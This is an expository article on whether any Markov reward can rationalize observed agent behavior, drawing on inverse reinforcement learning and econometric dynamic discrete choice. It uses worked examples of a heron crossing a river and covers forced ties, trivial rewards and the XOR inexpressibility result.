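# Which behavior can no Markov reward explain? Testable restrictions from reward optimality

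## What does it mean for a reward to explain behavior?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, the agent picks an action and receives a number, the reward, and the world moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, looks for behavior that maximizes a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice (a branch of econometrics) try to infer the reward from observed behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that these last two fields arose separately but arrived at similar mathematics.

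Work in both fields usually assumes that there is a reward to find, but this assumption can fail. An observer who knows the states, actions and probabilities may discover that no reward of the kind under consideration would make an agent's behavior optimal. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that, to an econometrician, a model is a set of falsifiable restrictions. The hypothesis that an agent maximizes a reward should be tested the same way, by asking which behavior, if any, would contradict it.

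Economists have asked for decades when a utility function can explain what a shopper buys. Chambers and Echenique, in *Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Paul Samuelson with the idea that consumers reveal their preferences through their purchases. On this view, a consumer who picks one basket of goods when they could have afforded another must find the first at least as good. A list of purchases can imply contradictory preferences, and Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition under which some utility function fits the list.

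### Environments, rewards and policies

Suppose a heron lives by a river. Each day it stands on the north or south bank and can either stay or cross. Crossing always succeeds. The heron starts in the north, and it weighs tomorrow's reward at 0.9 of today's, the day after's at 0.81, and so on. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor (here 0.9) make up an environment, which is what *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls a Markov decision process without its reward.

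A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, not on earlier history or the date. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for this restriction, including that it is standard in reinforcement learning and that rewards over whole histories may be hopeless to learn. For example, a Markov reward could give the heron 1 for each day it stays on the south bank, −2 when it crosses from the north, and 0 otherwise. A bonus for the third day in a row on the south bank would not be Markov, because the bank alone does not determine how long the heron has been there. A state-only reward is even narrower, since it gives the same number for a day on the north bank whether the heron stays or crosses.

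A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward, and the action value Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under optimal behavior the two satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over the actions a.

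Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and P(s′|s,a) the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in s; the sum runs over all possible next states. For the heron, staying in the south forever yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V(south) = 10. Crossing from the north gives a reward of −2 and puts the bird in the south a day later, for a total of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Staying north for one more day and then acting optimally gives 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. So V(north) = 7, and the optimal policy is to cross when in the north and stay when in the south.

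The same value comes out of a different calculation, one that separates what the agent does from what it is after. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits each state-action pair. The definition does not require a stationary policy: *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) applies it to agents with memory as well. The heron has four stationary policies that involve no randomness:

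| Policy, starting north | North, stay | North, cross | South, stay | South, cross | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, then stay south | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Cross every day | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | −10.53 |
| Stay north; would stay if south | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay north; would cross if south | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get a policy's value, multiply each entry in its row by the reward for that pair and add up. For the first row this is 1 × (−2) + 9 × 1 = 7. Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and for a given policy it is also linear in the rewards. That second fact is the useful one for an observer who does not know the rewards. If the heron crosses and settles in the south, and if this is optimal, then the unknown numbers must satisfy

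r(north, cross) + 9 r(south, stay) ≥ 10 r(north, stay), and

r(north, cross) + 9 r(south, stay) ≥ 5.26 r(north, cross) + 4.74 r(south, cross).

Two inequalities are enough, because at least one optimal policy is always stationary and deterministic. Finding a reward that explains the behavior now means solving a list of linear conditions on the reward.

### What the observer sees and what the observer asks

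The length of that list depends on the evidence. Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who sees the agent's full policy, including what it would do in every state, from one who sees only a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. A trajectory shows the policy only in the states it passes through. If a heron spends the whole year in the north, the observer doesn't learn what it would do in the south, so a reward explains the trajectory if it fits at least one way of completing the policy.

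A long record of behavior reveals more of the agent's policy when the agent randomizes. Some models assume that the agent is entropy-regularized, meaning that it maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness and so takes every action with positive probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if every state can be reached from every other, such an agent eventually takes every action in every state, and an observer can estimate the whole policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state. An agent without the bonus typically takes only one action in each state.

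The observer may also see a set of policies, such as those of one heron over several seasons, or of several herons that supposedly want the same thing. Abel and colleagues studied this case for a designer who has a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes exactly those optimal. The same mathematics applies when the set holds the policies an observer saw agents follow. Finally, the observer may see policies in several environments that share their states and actions, as when a psychologist watches one mouse in a series of mazes.

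A reward rationalizes an agent's behavior if all of the behavior is optimal under that reward in the given environment or environments. If no reward in an allowed class rationalizes the behavior, the observer has refuted the hypothesis that the agent maximizes a reward in that class. A testable restriction is a condition that behavior must meet for some reward in the class to rationalize it.

### Constant rewards and ties

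As it stands, the question always has the same answer, because a constant reward explains any behavior. Each row of the heron's table adds up to 10, since a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 whatever the bird does. Every policy has the same value, so every policy is optimal. This holds for any set of policies in any number of environments. Amin and Singh conclude that no sequence of experiments can exclude a constant reward. They add that an agent with such a reward could behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with definite aims.

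It does not help much to ban constants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward trivial on a set of policies if all of them have the same value under it, and rewards that look far from constant can be trivial. Pay the heron 1 for staying in the south and 10 for crossing back north, charge it 9 for crossing south, and give it 0 for staying north. All four policies are then worth exactly 0. The recipe behind these numbers is general. Pick any function h of the state, here h(north) = 0 and h(south) = 10, and set

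r(s,a) = h(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′).

Whatever the agent does, the discounted amount subtracted each day for the next state cancels, on average, the amount added the next day for being there, leaving only h of the starting state. Economists deal with the corresponding problem by restricting the utility function. The tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) require a utility that rises with consumption, or at least one for which every bundle has a better one nearby. This rules out a consumer who is indifferent to everything. Rewards on states and actions have no such natural direction; for example, nobody can assume in advance that the south bank is better than the north.

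The remedy is to restrict the ties themselves. A reward rationalizes behavior weakly if the behavior is optimal under it, possibly along with much else. It rationalizes the behavior strictly if every behavior that differs in a reached state does worse. The words "in a reached state" are there because of the last two rows of the table. Those policies differ only in what the heron would do in the south, where it never goes, so their occupancy measures are identical and no reward can separate them. Abel and colleagues use an example of just this kind to show that a reward cannot always make one chosen policy better than all others. A failure of that sort is harmless, since it has no bearing on anything the agent does. (Consumer theory has a similar pair of standards. According to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a stricter axiom applies when the consumer has a single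 best bundle at each budget.)

The heron's original reward passes the strict test for the bird that crosses and settles, because doing so is worth 7, more than any alternative. Suppose the same bird, with its reward unchanged, crosses and settles in one season but stays in the north throughout another. Some reward still fits both seasons. If the reward for each day in the south stays at 1 and the penalty for crossing rises from 2 to 9, settling in the south is worth −9 + 9 = 0, the same as never leaving. A slightly smaller penalty would make staying a mistake, and a slightly larger one would make crossing a mistake. Other rewards also fit both seasons, but all of them must make the heron exactly indifferent between crossing and staying when it is on the north bank.

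A pattern of choice can fall into one of three cases. It is excluded if no reward in the class makes it optimal. It may be optimal only through ties, as in the example of the two seasons. Or some reward may make it strictly optimal, in which case observing it rules out nothing. Most classes of interest include trivial rewards, so exclusion is rare unless something bans them, and much of what looks like a refutation is a forced tie. How much a forced tie should count against a reward is partly a matter of judgment. Exact indifference is a coincidence if rewards could have been any numbers, but an agent may well be indifferent between two routes of equal length.

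### Existence and identification

Most of the literature is about which reward an agent has, rather than whether any reward explains its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterizing the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Existence concerns whether this set contains any nontrivial rewards, while identification concerns how large the set is, and it is usually large. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards may fit the data equally well even with unlimited data.

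Some of this ambiguity is only a matter of units. If the heron's rewards all double, or all rise by 5, its behavior stays the same in every environment. Amin and Singh separate this kind of ambiguity from the kind that further observation could remove. Suppose the observer already knows that a day in the south gives a reward of 1 and that staying north or crossing back gives 0. A heron that crosses and settles in the south could then have any crossing cost between 0 and 9. If we read the discount factor as the heron's chance of living to the next day, a new predator could lower it from 0.9 to 0.8. Settling in the south would then be worth 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4 before the cost of crossing. Herons with crossing costs of 2 and 8 would both have crossed before the predator came, but now only the one with a cost of 2 would.

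This is why Cao and colleagues distinguish between finding some reward that fits and finding the specific reward an agent faces. Only the second supports predictions about a changed environment. The ambiguity does not affect a test of whether a fitting reward exists. Behavior passes if any reward in the class fits, even one unlike the agent's real motives, and a failure rules out every reward in the class. A pass is therefore weak evidence about what the agent wants.

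### What decides the answer

Whether a reward can explain a behavior depends first on which rewards are allowed. Suppose the heron crosses the river every day. If rewards may depend on actions, a reward for each crossing makes crossing strictly optimal, but rewarding whatever the agent does would explain many other behaviors too. If the reward may depend only on which bank the heron is on, the optimality inequalities require the two banks to have equal value, so crossing is optimal only because it ties with staying.

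Each additional environment adds inequalities that the same unknown reward values must satisfy. Abel and colleagues prove that a set of policies can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Some distinctions between rewards also matter only when there are several environments. Within one environment, a reward that depends on the next state reduces to one that depends only on state and action, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues note, because only its average over next states affects a policy's value. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so the reduced reward may not be equivalent in another environment.

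Finally, whether a reward explains behavior depends on how the states are described, which the observer usually chooses. Suppose a heron leaves the north bank only on Sundays. If the only states are north and south, the bird sometimes stays and sometimes crosses in the same state, and a reward can explain this only if the two actions are equally good there. The bird's policy becomes consistent if there are fourteen states, one for each bank on each day of the week, and a small reward for crossing on Sundays then explains when it leaves.

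## Can one policy in one environment ever fail the test?

No, as long as the policy is stationary and deterministic and the reward may depend on the action. Take any such policy π, and pay the agent 1 whenever it does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise:

r(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 if not.

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). This is the highest possible total, because no step gives more than 1. If the agent takes a different action at step t, it loses γᵗ and can't make up the loss, because π would already receive the maximum at every later step. So π is optimal from every state, and any behavior that differs from π in a state it reaches does worse, even if that behavior randomizes or depends on the past. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, and it works for every discount factor strictly between 0 and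 1.

Crossing the river every day is optimal for the heron if each crossing earns a reward of 1 and each day of staying earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth 10, and skipping the first crossing lowers the value to 9. Crossing every day remains the only optimal policy even if all four rewards change, each by any amount below 0.05 in either direction.

Cao and colleagues mention the same construction with any positive reward in place of 1. The reward must be equal, or nearly equal, in all states. Suppose a heron always stays on whichever bank it is on, and we try to explain this with a reward of 1 for staying on the north bank and 100 for staying on the south bank. A heron on the north bank would then do far better by crossing.

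The reward that pays for whatever the agent does belongs to a large family. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and set

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − c(s,a),

where c is a fine that is zero for the action π prescribes and positive for every other action. Without the fine, this is the recipe for trivial rewards from the first section, under which all policies tie. The fine breaks the ties in favor of π. Setting v to 10 on both banks and the fine to 1 gives back the payments of 1 and 0. Every reward that makes π strictly optimal in every state has this form, and v is then its value function.

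### Agents that randomize

A heron that crosses from the north on 80% of days and stays on the rest has no single action to pay for. If it cares only about reward, the two actions must tie. An entropy-regularized heron can mix them without a tie, because it also values randomness. Its optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where λ is the weight on the bonus for randomness, and V and Q now include that bonus. The better an action is, the more often the bird takes it. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s). Since Q is also the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, we can solve for the reward:

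r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

Cao and colleagues prove that this formula also works in the other direction. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of value v(s) for each state, the formula gives the one reward under which that policy is optimal and v is the value function. The step that needs proof is that v is the agent's true value function under this reward. At the state where the true value minus v is smallest, the difference is at least γ times an average of the differences in the possible next states, so it is at least γ times itself. Because γ is below 1, the smallest difference cannot be negative. A similar argument shows that the largest difference cannot be positive, so the true value equals v in every state.

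The formula has the same form as the one for deterministic policies, with a penalty of −λ log π(a|s), so rarer actions receive larger penalties. The table applies it to a heron with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each of the last three columns is a complete explanation of the same behavior.

| Choice | Frequency | Reward if v is 0 on both banks | Reward if v is 0 north, 10 south | Reward if staying must pay 0 |
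|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| North, cross | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 | 14.92 |
| South, stay | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| South, cross | 0.1 | −2.30 | 7.70 | −15.73 |

When v is 0 on both banks, the reward for each choice is the logarithm of how often the heron makes it, and the future doesn't affect its decisions. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a constant value function like this, and so treat the agent as myopic. In the next column, the heron dislikes crossing south but does it because the south bank has the higher value. In the last column, the north bank has the higher value, about 16 against 1, but the heron leaves it because the crossing itself is so rewarding.

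The theorem excludes policies that never take some action, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This hardly helps an observer refute the model, since no finite record can show that an agent would never take a particular action.

### Counting rewards and observations

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 unknown numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observer learns only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 numbers free, the values v(s), and no restriction on the policy. One of the 10 raises or lowers all rewards by the same amount, while the other nine change how rewards in different states compare.

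But this count doesn't prove that a solution exists. Tang (2009) warns in *Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes* that a linear system can have more unknowns than equations and still have no solution. For example, no three numbers add up to both 1 and 2. That problem can't arise here because, once we have chosen v, each of the 40 rewards appears in an equation of its own, so no two equations can require different values for the same reward.

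### The same result in economics

Tang's warning concerns dynamic discrete choice, where the randomness in behavior has a different source. Each action gives the agent a utility that depends on the observed state, plus a random shock that only the agent sees. The heron might see how rough the water is today, while the observer knows only which bank the bird is on. If the shocks follow a type-1 extreme value distribution, which is the most common assumption, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as those of an entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1, so the formula of Cao and colleagues applies here too.

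Economists had reached this conclusion in a different way. Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, proved that choices do not identify the agent's utilities and discount factor, but his proof assumed there were no shocks. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, included shocks and showed exactly how much remains undetermined. In their two-period model, the analyst can choose any discount factor, any continuous distribution of shocks, and any current utilities and future values for one reference action. Exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data.

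Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, spell out the construction for an agent with no final period. The last column of the table follows their steps, with staying as the reference action:

1. Set the reward for staying to 0 on both banks.
2. Work out how much the heron gains, on average, from being free to choose instead of having to stay. With these shocks the gain is minus the logarithm of the frequency of staying, which is 1.61 in the north and 0.11 in the south.
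3. Find the value of staying today and choosing freely afterwards. In the north this value must equal 0.9 × (1.61 + itself), which makes it 14.48. In the south it is 0.95.
4. Compare frequencies. The heron crosses from the north four times as often as it stays, so crossing must be worth log 4 = 1.39 more than staying, or 15.87.
5. Subtract the discounted value of arriving in the south, which is 0.95. The remaining 14.92 is the reward for crossing.

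If the discount factor is 0, so that the heron ignores future rewards, a reward of 1.39 for crossing from the north and −2.20 for crossing back explains the same frequencies. The data therefore can't show whether the heron plans ahead.

These papers differ on who first showed that the model is untestable. Tang proves that any pattern of choice probabilities fits a model with two actions and no final period, even if the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks. He presents this as the first formal proof that the model cannot be tested, rather than that its utilities cannot be identified. But Magnac and Thesmar's earlier "exactly one" result already implies that at least one set of utilities fits any choice probabilities. Abbring and Daljord base their claim that the unrestricted model has "no empirical content" on a version of Magnac and Thesmar's proposition.

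Rust (2013), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, thinks that a theory able to accommodate any behavior explains none of it. He thinks econometricians, himself included, have become so good at finding preferences and beliefs that make a choice optimal that it is no longer clear what a bad decision would look like. The models economists estimate are testable because of further assumptions, for example that some variable affects future utility but not current utility.

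### When beliefs are unknown too

So far, both the observer and the agent have known the environment. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, shows that if the observer knows neither the agent's payoffs nor its beliefs, expected utility maximization rules out no behavior, even behavior with no consistent pattern.

In Zambrano's example, a person decides each day whether to carry an umbrella, and an analyst records the decision and the weather. Suppose the utility is 1 for having an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the person put the chance of sun at 1/4 on each day they took the umbrella and at 3/4 on each day they left it. Then every decision maximizes expected utility, even if the person carried the umbrella on every sunny day and got wet on every rainy one, because we assigned the beliefs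 to fit the person's actions, and they need not match the weather. Zambrano proves that such beliefs can always come from a single coherent probability distribution over all future weather.

The reward in this example is quite sensible and stays the same every day, and an observer can explain whatever the person does by attributing suitable beliefs to them. An observer who knows the transition probabilities, and assumes that the agent knows them too, can't choose the beliefs to fit the behavior.

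Partial knowledge of the person's beliefs may not be enough. Suppose the analyst learns that the person regards the order of sunny and rainy days as irrelevant. The person could still be certain from the start about how often it rains, and utilities that make the two actions tie at that frequency would fit any sequence of decisions. This argument fails if the analyst also knows that the person began with an open mind about the frequency of rain. The person's beliefs then settle as evidence comes in, and utilities that fit endless switching would have to depend on where the beliefs settle.

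### Where the argument stops working

Except for Zambrano's theorem, these results concern one stationary policy in one environment, with a reward that may depend on the action. Dropping any of these conditions creates testable restrictions.

The argument fails if the policy is not stationary, because a Markov reward depends on the state and action but not on the date. Cao and colleagues discuss an agent with a deadline, whose policy may change as time runs out. If the reward may also change from date to date, it can again produce any policy in which every action has positive probability. If the reward must stay fixed, a suitable one is not guaranteed to exist. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 periods, the observer must explain 300 independent probabilities with only 40 rewards.

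A second environment can show that a reward function that simply rewards whatever the agent does is wrong. Suppose the river floods and half of all attempts to cross fail. A heron that gets 1 for each attempt should keep trying every day, because its reward doesn't depend on where it ends up. If the heron gives up, this reward is wrong. Some other reward may fit the behavior both before and after the flood, but the observer can no longer write one down just by looking at what the heron did.

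A state-only reward doesn't depend on the action, so it can make one action better than another only through where that action leads. In the example with 10 states, it has 10 unknown numbers instead of 40, while an entropy-regularized agent's policy still provides 30 numbers.

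## What do inconsistent choices in the same state rule out?

Suppose a heron on the north bank stays there on Monday and crosses on Tuesday. It may be following the calendar, reacting to something that happened earlier, or choosing at random. In each case, if the future has no end and the reward depends only on the state and the action, the behavior is optimal only if staying and crossing are equally good on the north bank. So no reward makes inconsistent behavior strictly optimal, but a reward under which the two actions are equally good can make it weakly optimal.

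### Why the actions must tie

The gap of an action is V(s) − Q(s,a), the value the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. The gap is zero for the best actions and positive for all others. In the first section's example, crossing from the north is worth 7 and staying is worth 6.3, so staying has a gap of 0.7.

Every reward fits the previous section's formula, with the gap as the fine:

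r(s,a) = V(s) − gap(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

When we add up the discounted rewards of any behavior at all, the V terms after the first cancel on average, just as they do for trivial rewards. What remains is

value of the behavior = V(starting state) − expected discounted sum of the gaps.

The calculation doesn't assume that the agent chooses the same way on every visit, so it also applies when choices depend on the date, the past or a coin toss. A heron that waits two days in the north before crossing loses 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.33, and its value is 5.67. A heron that tosses a coin every morning until it crosses loses 0.64 on average. Since gaps are never negative, behavior is optimal exactly when it never includes an action with a positive gap. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this by supposing that the agent plays for one period, then stops and collects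 V. No dependence on history can earn more than the best single action, and repeating the argument for each period extends it to the whole future.

An agent that takes two different actions in the same state can therefore be optimal only if both actions have a gap of zero. It can't be strictly optimal, because an agent that always took one of the two would do equally well. Neither action becomes better on a later date, because a heron on the north bank faces the same problem, with no final day, on day 300 as on day 3.

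A small change in the transition probabilities can break such ties. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second has these probabilities reversed. If p is exactly 1/2, every mixture of the two actions is optimal. If p is 0.501, the agent should always take the first.

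### When the agent tries everything

Each additional action that an agent uses in a state adds one equation that the reward must satisfy. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, an agent that uses two actions in one state and one action in every other state imposes a single equation on the 40 rewards. An agent that at some point uses every action in every state imposes 30 equations. All its gaps must then be zero, so the reward must equal V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), which is the first section's formula for trivial rewards. One occurrence of each action in each state is enough, because an exact maximizer never chooses a suboptimal action.

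A trivial reward can look like a definite aim. In the first section's example, a bird that starts in the south and crosses every day gets the same discounted total, 10, as one that stays in the south forever. But its daily rewards are 10, −9, 10, −9 and so on, which looks like a strong preference for going north. Designers of learning systems sometimes add such terms to a reward on purpose. This technique, called potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains.

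### Which sets of policies can be optimal

The gap argument also shows exactly which policies can be optimal together. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove that a set of stationary policies is the complete optimal set of some reward if and only if we can assign each state a nonempty list of good actions so that the set consists of all stationary policies that use only good actions, in any combination and with any probabilities.

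Given a list of good actions for each state, a reward of 0 for good actions and −1 for all others makes a policy optimal exactly when it takes only good actions. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same action values, so the good actions in each state are those with the highest value.

With two states and two actions, the optimal actions in each state can be the first, the second, or both, which makes nine possible sets of optimal deterministic policies. The four deterministic policies form 15 nonempty sets, so the other six can't be the complete set of optimal deterministic policies for any reward. Similarly, Skalse and Abate point out that no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would have to be optimal too.

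The characterization requires policies to be optimal from every state. Grand-Clément gives an example where it fails for policies that are optimal only from one starting state. From the start, action 1 leads to a left room and action 2 to a right room. In the left room action 1 leads to a prize, and in the right room action 2 does. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the prize, as does one that always takes action 2, but an agent that tosses a coin at each step misses it half the time. Each consistent agent's policy picks the wrong action in the room it never enters, and the coin-tossing agent sometimes takes that action there. An observer should therefore combine only actions that agents actually took, not those their policies prescribe in states they never reached.

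### Two policies that bring in two more

Abel and colleagues give the best-known example of a forced tie, called XOR after the logical operation "exclusive or". It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state.

Imagine a migrating heron that spends every summer on a river and every winter on the coast. In each place it fishes either by day (action 1) or by night (action 2), and this has no effect on where it goes next. Write (1,2) for fishing by day on the river and by night on the coast. If each step is one season, the bird starts in summer and the discount factor is 0.9, the occupancy measures are:

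| Policy | River, day | River, night | Coast, day | Coast, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| (2,1) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

Adding the rows for (1,2) and (2,1) gives the same totals as adding the rows for (1,1) and (2,2). Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so for every reward

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

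Suppose (1,2) and (2,1) are both optimal, with value M. Then the values of (1,1) and (2,2) add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M and are optimal too. Abel and colleagues add that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor avoids this.

Suppose half the herons in a colony follow (1,2) and the other half follow (2,1), so no bird fishes at the same time of day in both places. A Markov reward can make both policies optimal, but only by making the birds indifferent to when they fish. It then doesn't explain why the other two policies, (1,1) and (2,2), never appear. A reward that depended on how the bird fished last season could explain this, but it would not be Markov in these states. Similarly, no Markov reward can make optimal all the policies that always move in the same direction on a grid without making other policies optimal too.

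Abel and colleagues' main theorem is that some tasks of each of three kinds cannot be expressed by any Markov reward: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. An example based on XOR, where two choices should differ, proves all three parts. For trajectories, suppose that over two seasons, day then night and night then day must both beat day then day and night then night. The returns of the two preferred trajectories add up to the same total as the returns of the other two, so the preferred trajectories can't both have higher returns than each of the others.

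Requiring less than optimality doesn't help in this case. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) requires only that every good policy have a value above some threshold and every bad policy a value below it. Such a reward exists exactly when no weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the bad policies' occupancy measures. For the heron, the good pair and the bad pair have the same unweighted average occupancy measure, so no such reward exists.

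Miura's remedy is to use two rewards and set a minimum discounted total for each. The first reward is 1 each time the bird fishes by night, with a minimum total of 2. The second is −1 each time, with a minimum total of −8. So the discounted amount of night fishing must lie between 2 and 8. It is 4.74 for (1,2) and 5.26 for (2,1), but 0 for (1,1) and 10 for (2,2). Miura proves that enough such constraints can separate any good deterministic policies from bad deterministic ones, provided that no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. But an agent that only satisfies constraints isn't maximizing a reward, so this replaces the original hypothesis with another.

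### Checking a set by computer

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of deterministic policies, and either finds a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal from the starting state or shows that none exists:

1. List the fringe, meaning every policy outside the set that differs from some member in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measures of the members and the fringe policies.
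3. Require all members to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to find the reward that makes ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, this reward works. If not, no reward does.

For XOR, the fringe consists of (1,1) and (2,2). The sum of their values must be at least 2ε lower than the sum for (1,2) and (2,1), but the two sums are equal, so ε can't be positive.

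Checking only the fringe keeps the calculation small. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million deterministic policies, but each has only 30 neighbors that differ from it in one state. The fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal everywhere has a neighbor that is better from some state and worse from none. A chain of such improvements leads from any member of the set to an optimal policy. The chain can't leave the set, since its first step outside would land on a fringe policy, which has a lower value, so the set contains an optimal policy. A chain from any policy outside the set to that optimal policy must enter the set from the fringe, so the outside policy is no better than some fringe policy.

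The algorithm relies on rewards being free to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard when rewards must come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

They also ran the algorithm on random sets of policies to see how often a reward exists. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the policies in a set differed, and they drew 200 sets for each setting. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies.

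In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The fraction of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies differed more. This fraction was clearly higher under a looser standard, which lets the good policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every other policy. For the migrating heron, a reward of 1 for fishing by day meets this standard for the set of every policy except (2,2). The three good policies have values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and (2,2) has a value of 0. But no reward can make all three optimal without also making (2,2) optimal.

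The characterization by good actions explains much of this. Suppose every policy visits every state. Two policies can then be the only optimal deterministic ones just when they differ in a single state, since a difference in two states would bring in the recombined policies, as in XOR. With n states and k actions, the fraction of pairs that qualify is

n(k − 1) / (kⁿ − 1).

With four states and three actions, 8/80, or 10%, of pairs of deterministic policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. With five states, the share falls to about 4%. For sets of three policies in the four-state environment, it is about 0.1%. No set of five policies qualifies, because the number of optimal deterministic policies is the product of the numbers of optimal actions in each state, and with three actions that product can't be 5.

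These fractions apply to randomly chosen sets of policies and a strict test, whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal. They don't estimate how often real agents fail it. Someone who has only seen two policies can't assume that all the others are worse, and without that assumption a trivial reward always fits.

### How to test a claimed tie

An experimenter can test whether two actions are tied by adding a small bonus to one of them, for example by leaving a fish where the heron lands when it crosses from the north. If the heron was indifferent, it should now cross every time it is on the north bank.

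To see why, let b be the bonus, and let D(s) be how much it raises the optimal value in state s. D(north) is at least b, because crossing was already as good as any other action, so the heron can cross once, collect the bonus and then behave as before. D(south) is no larger than D(north), because the heron must return to the north before it can collect anything. If the heron stays in the north today, any bonus is at least a day away, so staying is worth at most V(north) + γD(north). This is less than the new optimal value, V(north) + D(north), by at least (1 − γ)b, which is positive however small the bonus is. The same argument works for any number of states and actions.

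The shortfall can be tiny. The bird that settled in the south one season and stayed in the north the next was indifferent because a day in the south gave a reward of 1 and crossing gave −9. With a bonus of 0.1 for crossing, going today is worth 0.1 and going tomorrow is worth 0.09, a difference an animal might not notice. A bonus of 0.1 for each day spent staying in the north is a much better test, because staying forever is then worth 1 while crossing is still worth 0. It's best to try a bonus on each action in turn, since an indifferent agent should always choose the action with the bonus.

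If the heron keeps mixing its choices, it was not indifferent in the way the reward required. This conclusion assumes that the heron notices the bonus fish and wants it, and that the bonus leaves the state unchanged. Eating makes the heron less hungry, so if hunger affects what it wants, the description of the state should have included hunger from the start.

### Agents that value randomness

Entropy-regularized agents are an exception because they can mix actions without a tie. Such an agent has exactly one optimal policy, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes for a standard model of this kind. With a constant reward, for instance, its only optimal policy for choosing among rock, paper and scissors is to play each equally often.

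An entropy-regularized agent with an infinite horizon has a unique optimal policy, so its probability of taking each action in a given state must be the same on every visit. If the heron's true probability of crossing is 80% in odd weeks and 60% in even weeks, no Markov reward on the two banks can explain its behavior. Even a trivial reward fails, because the bird would then take both actions equally often.

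The bonus test can distinguish this agent from an indifferent one. The heron in the previous section's table crosses from the north on 80% of days. A bonus of 0.1 for crossing from the north should raise that share to about 80.3%, whereas an indifferent heron would then cross from the north every day.

### Deadlines

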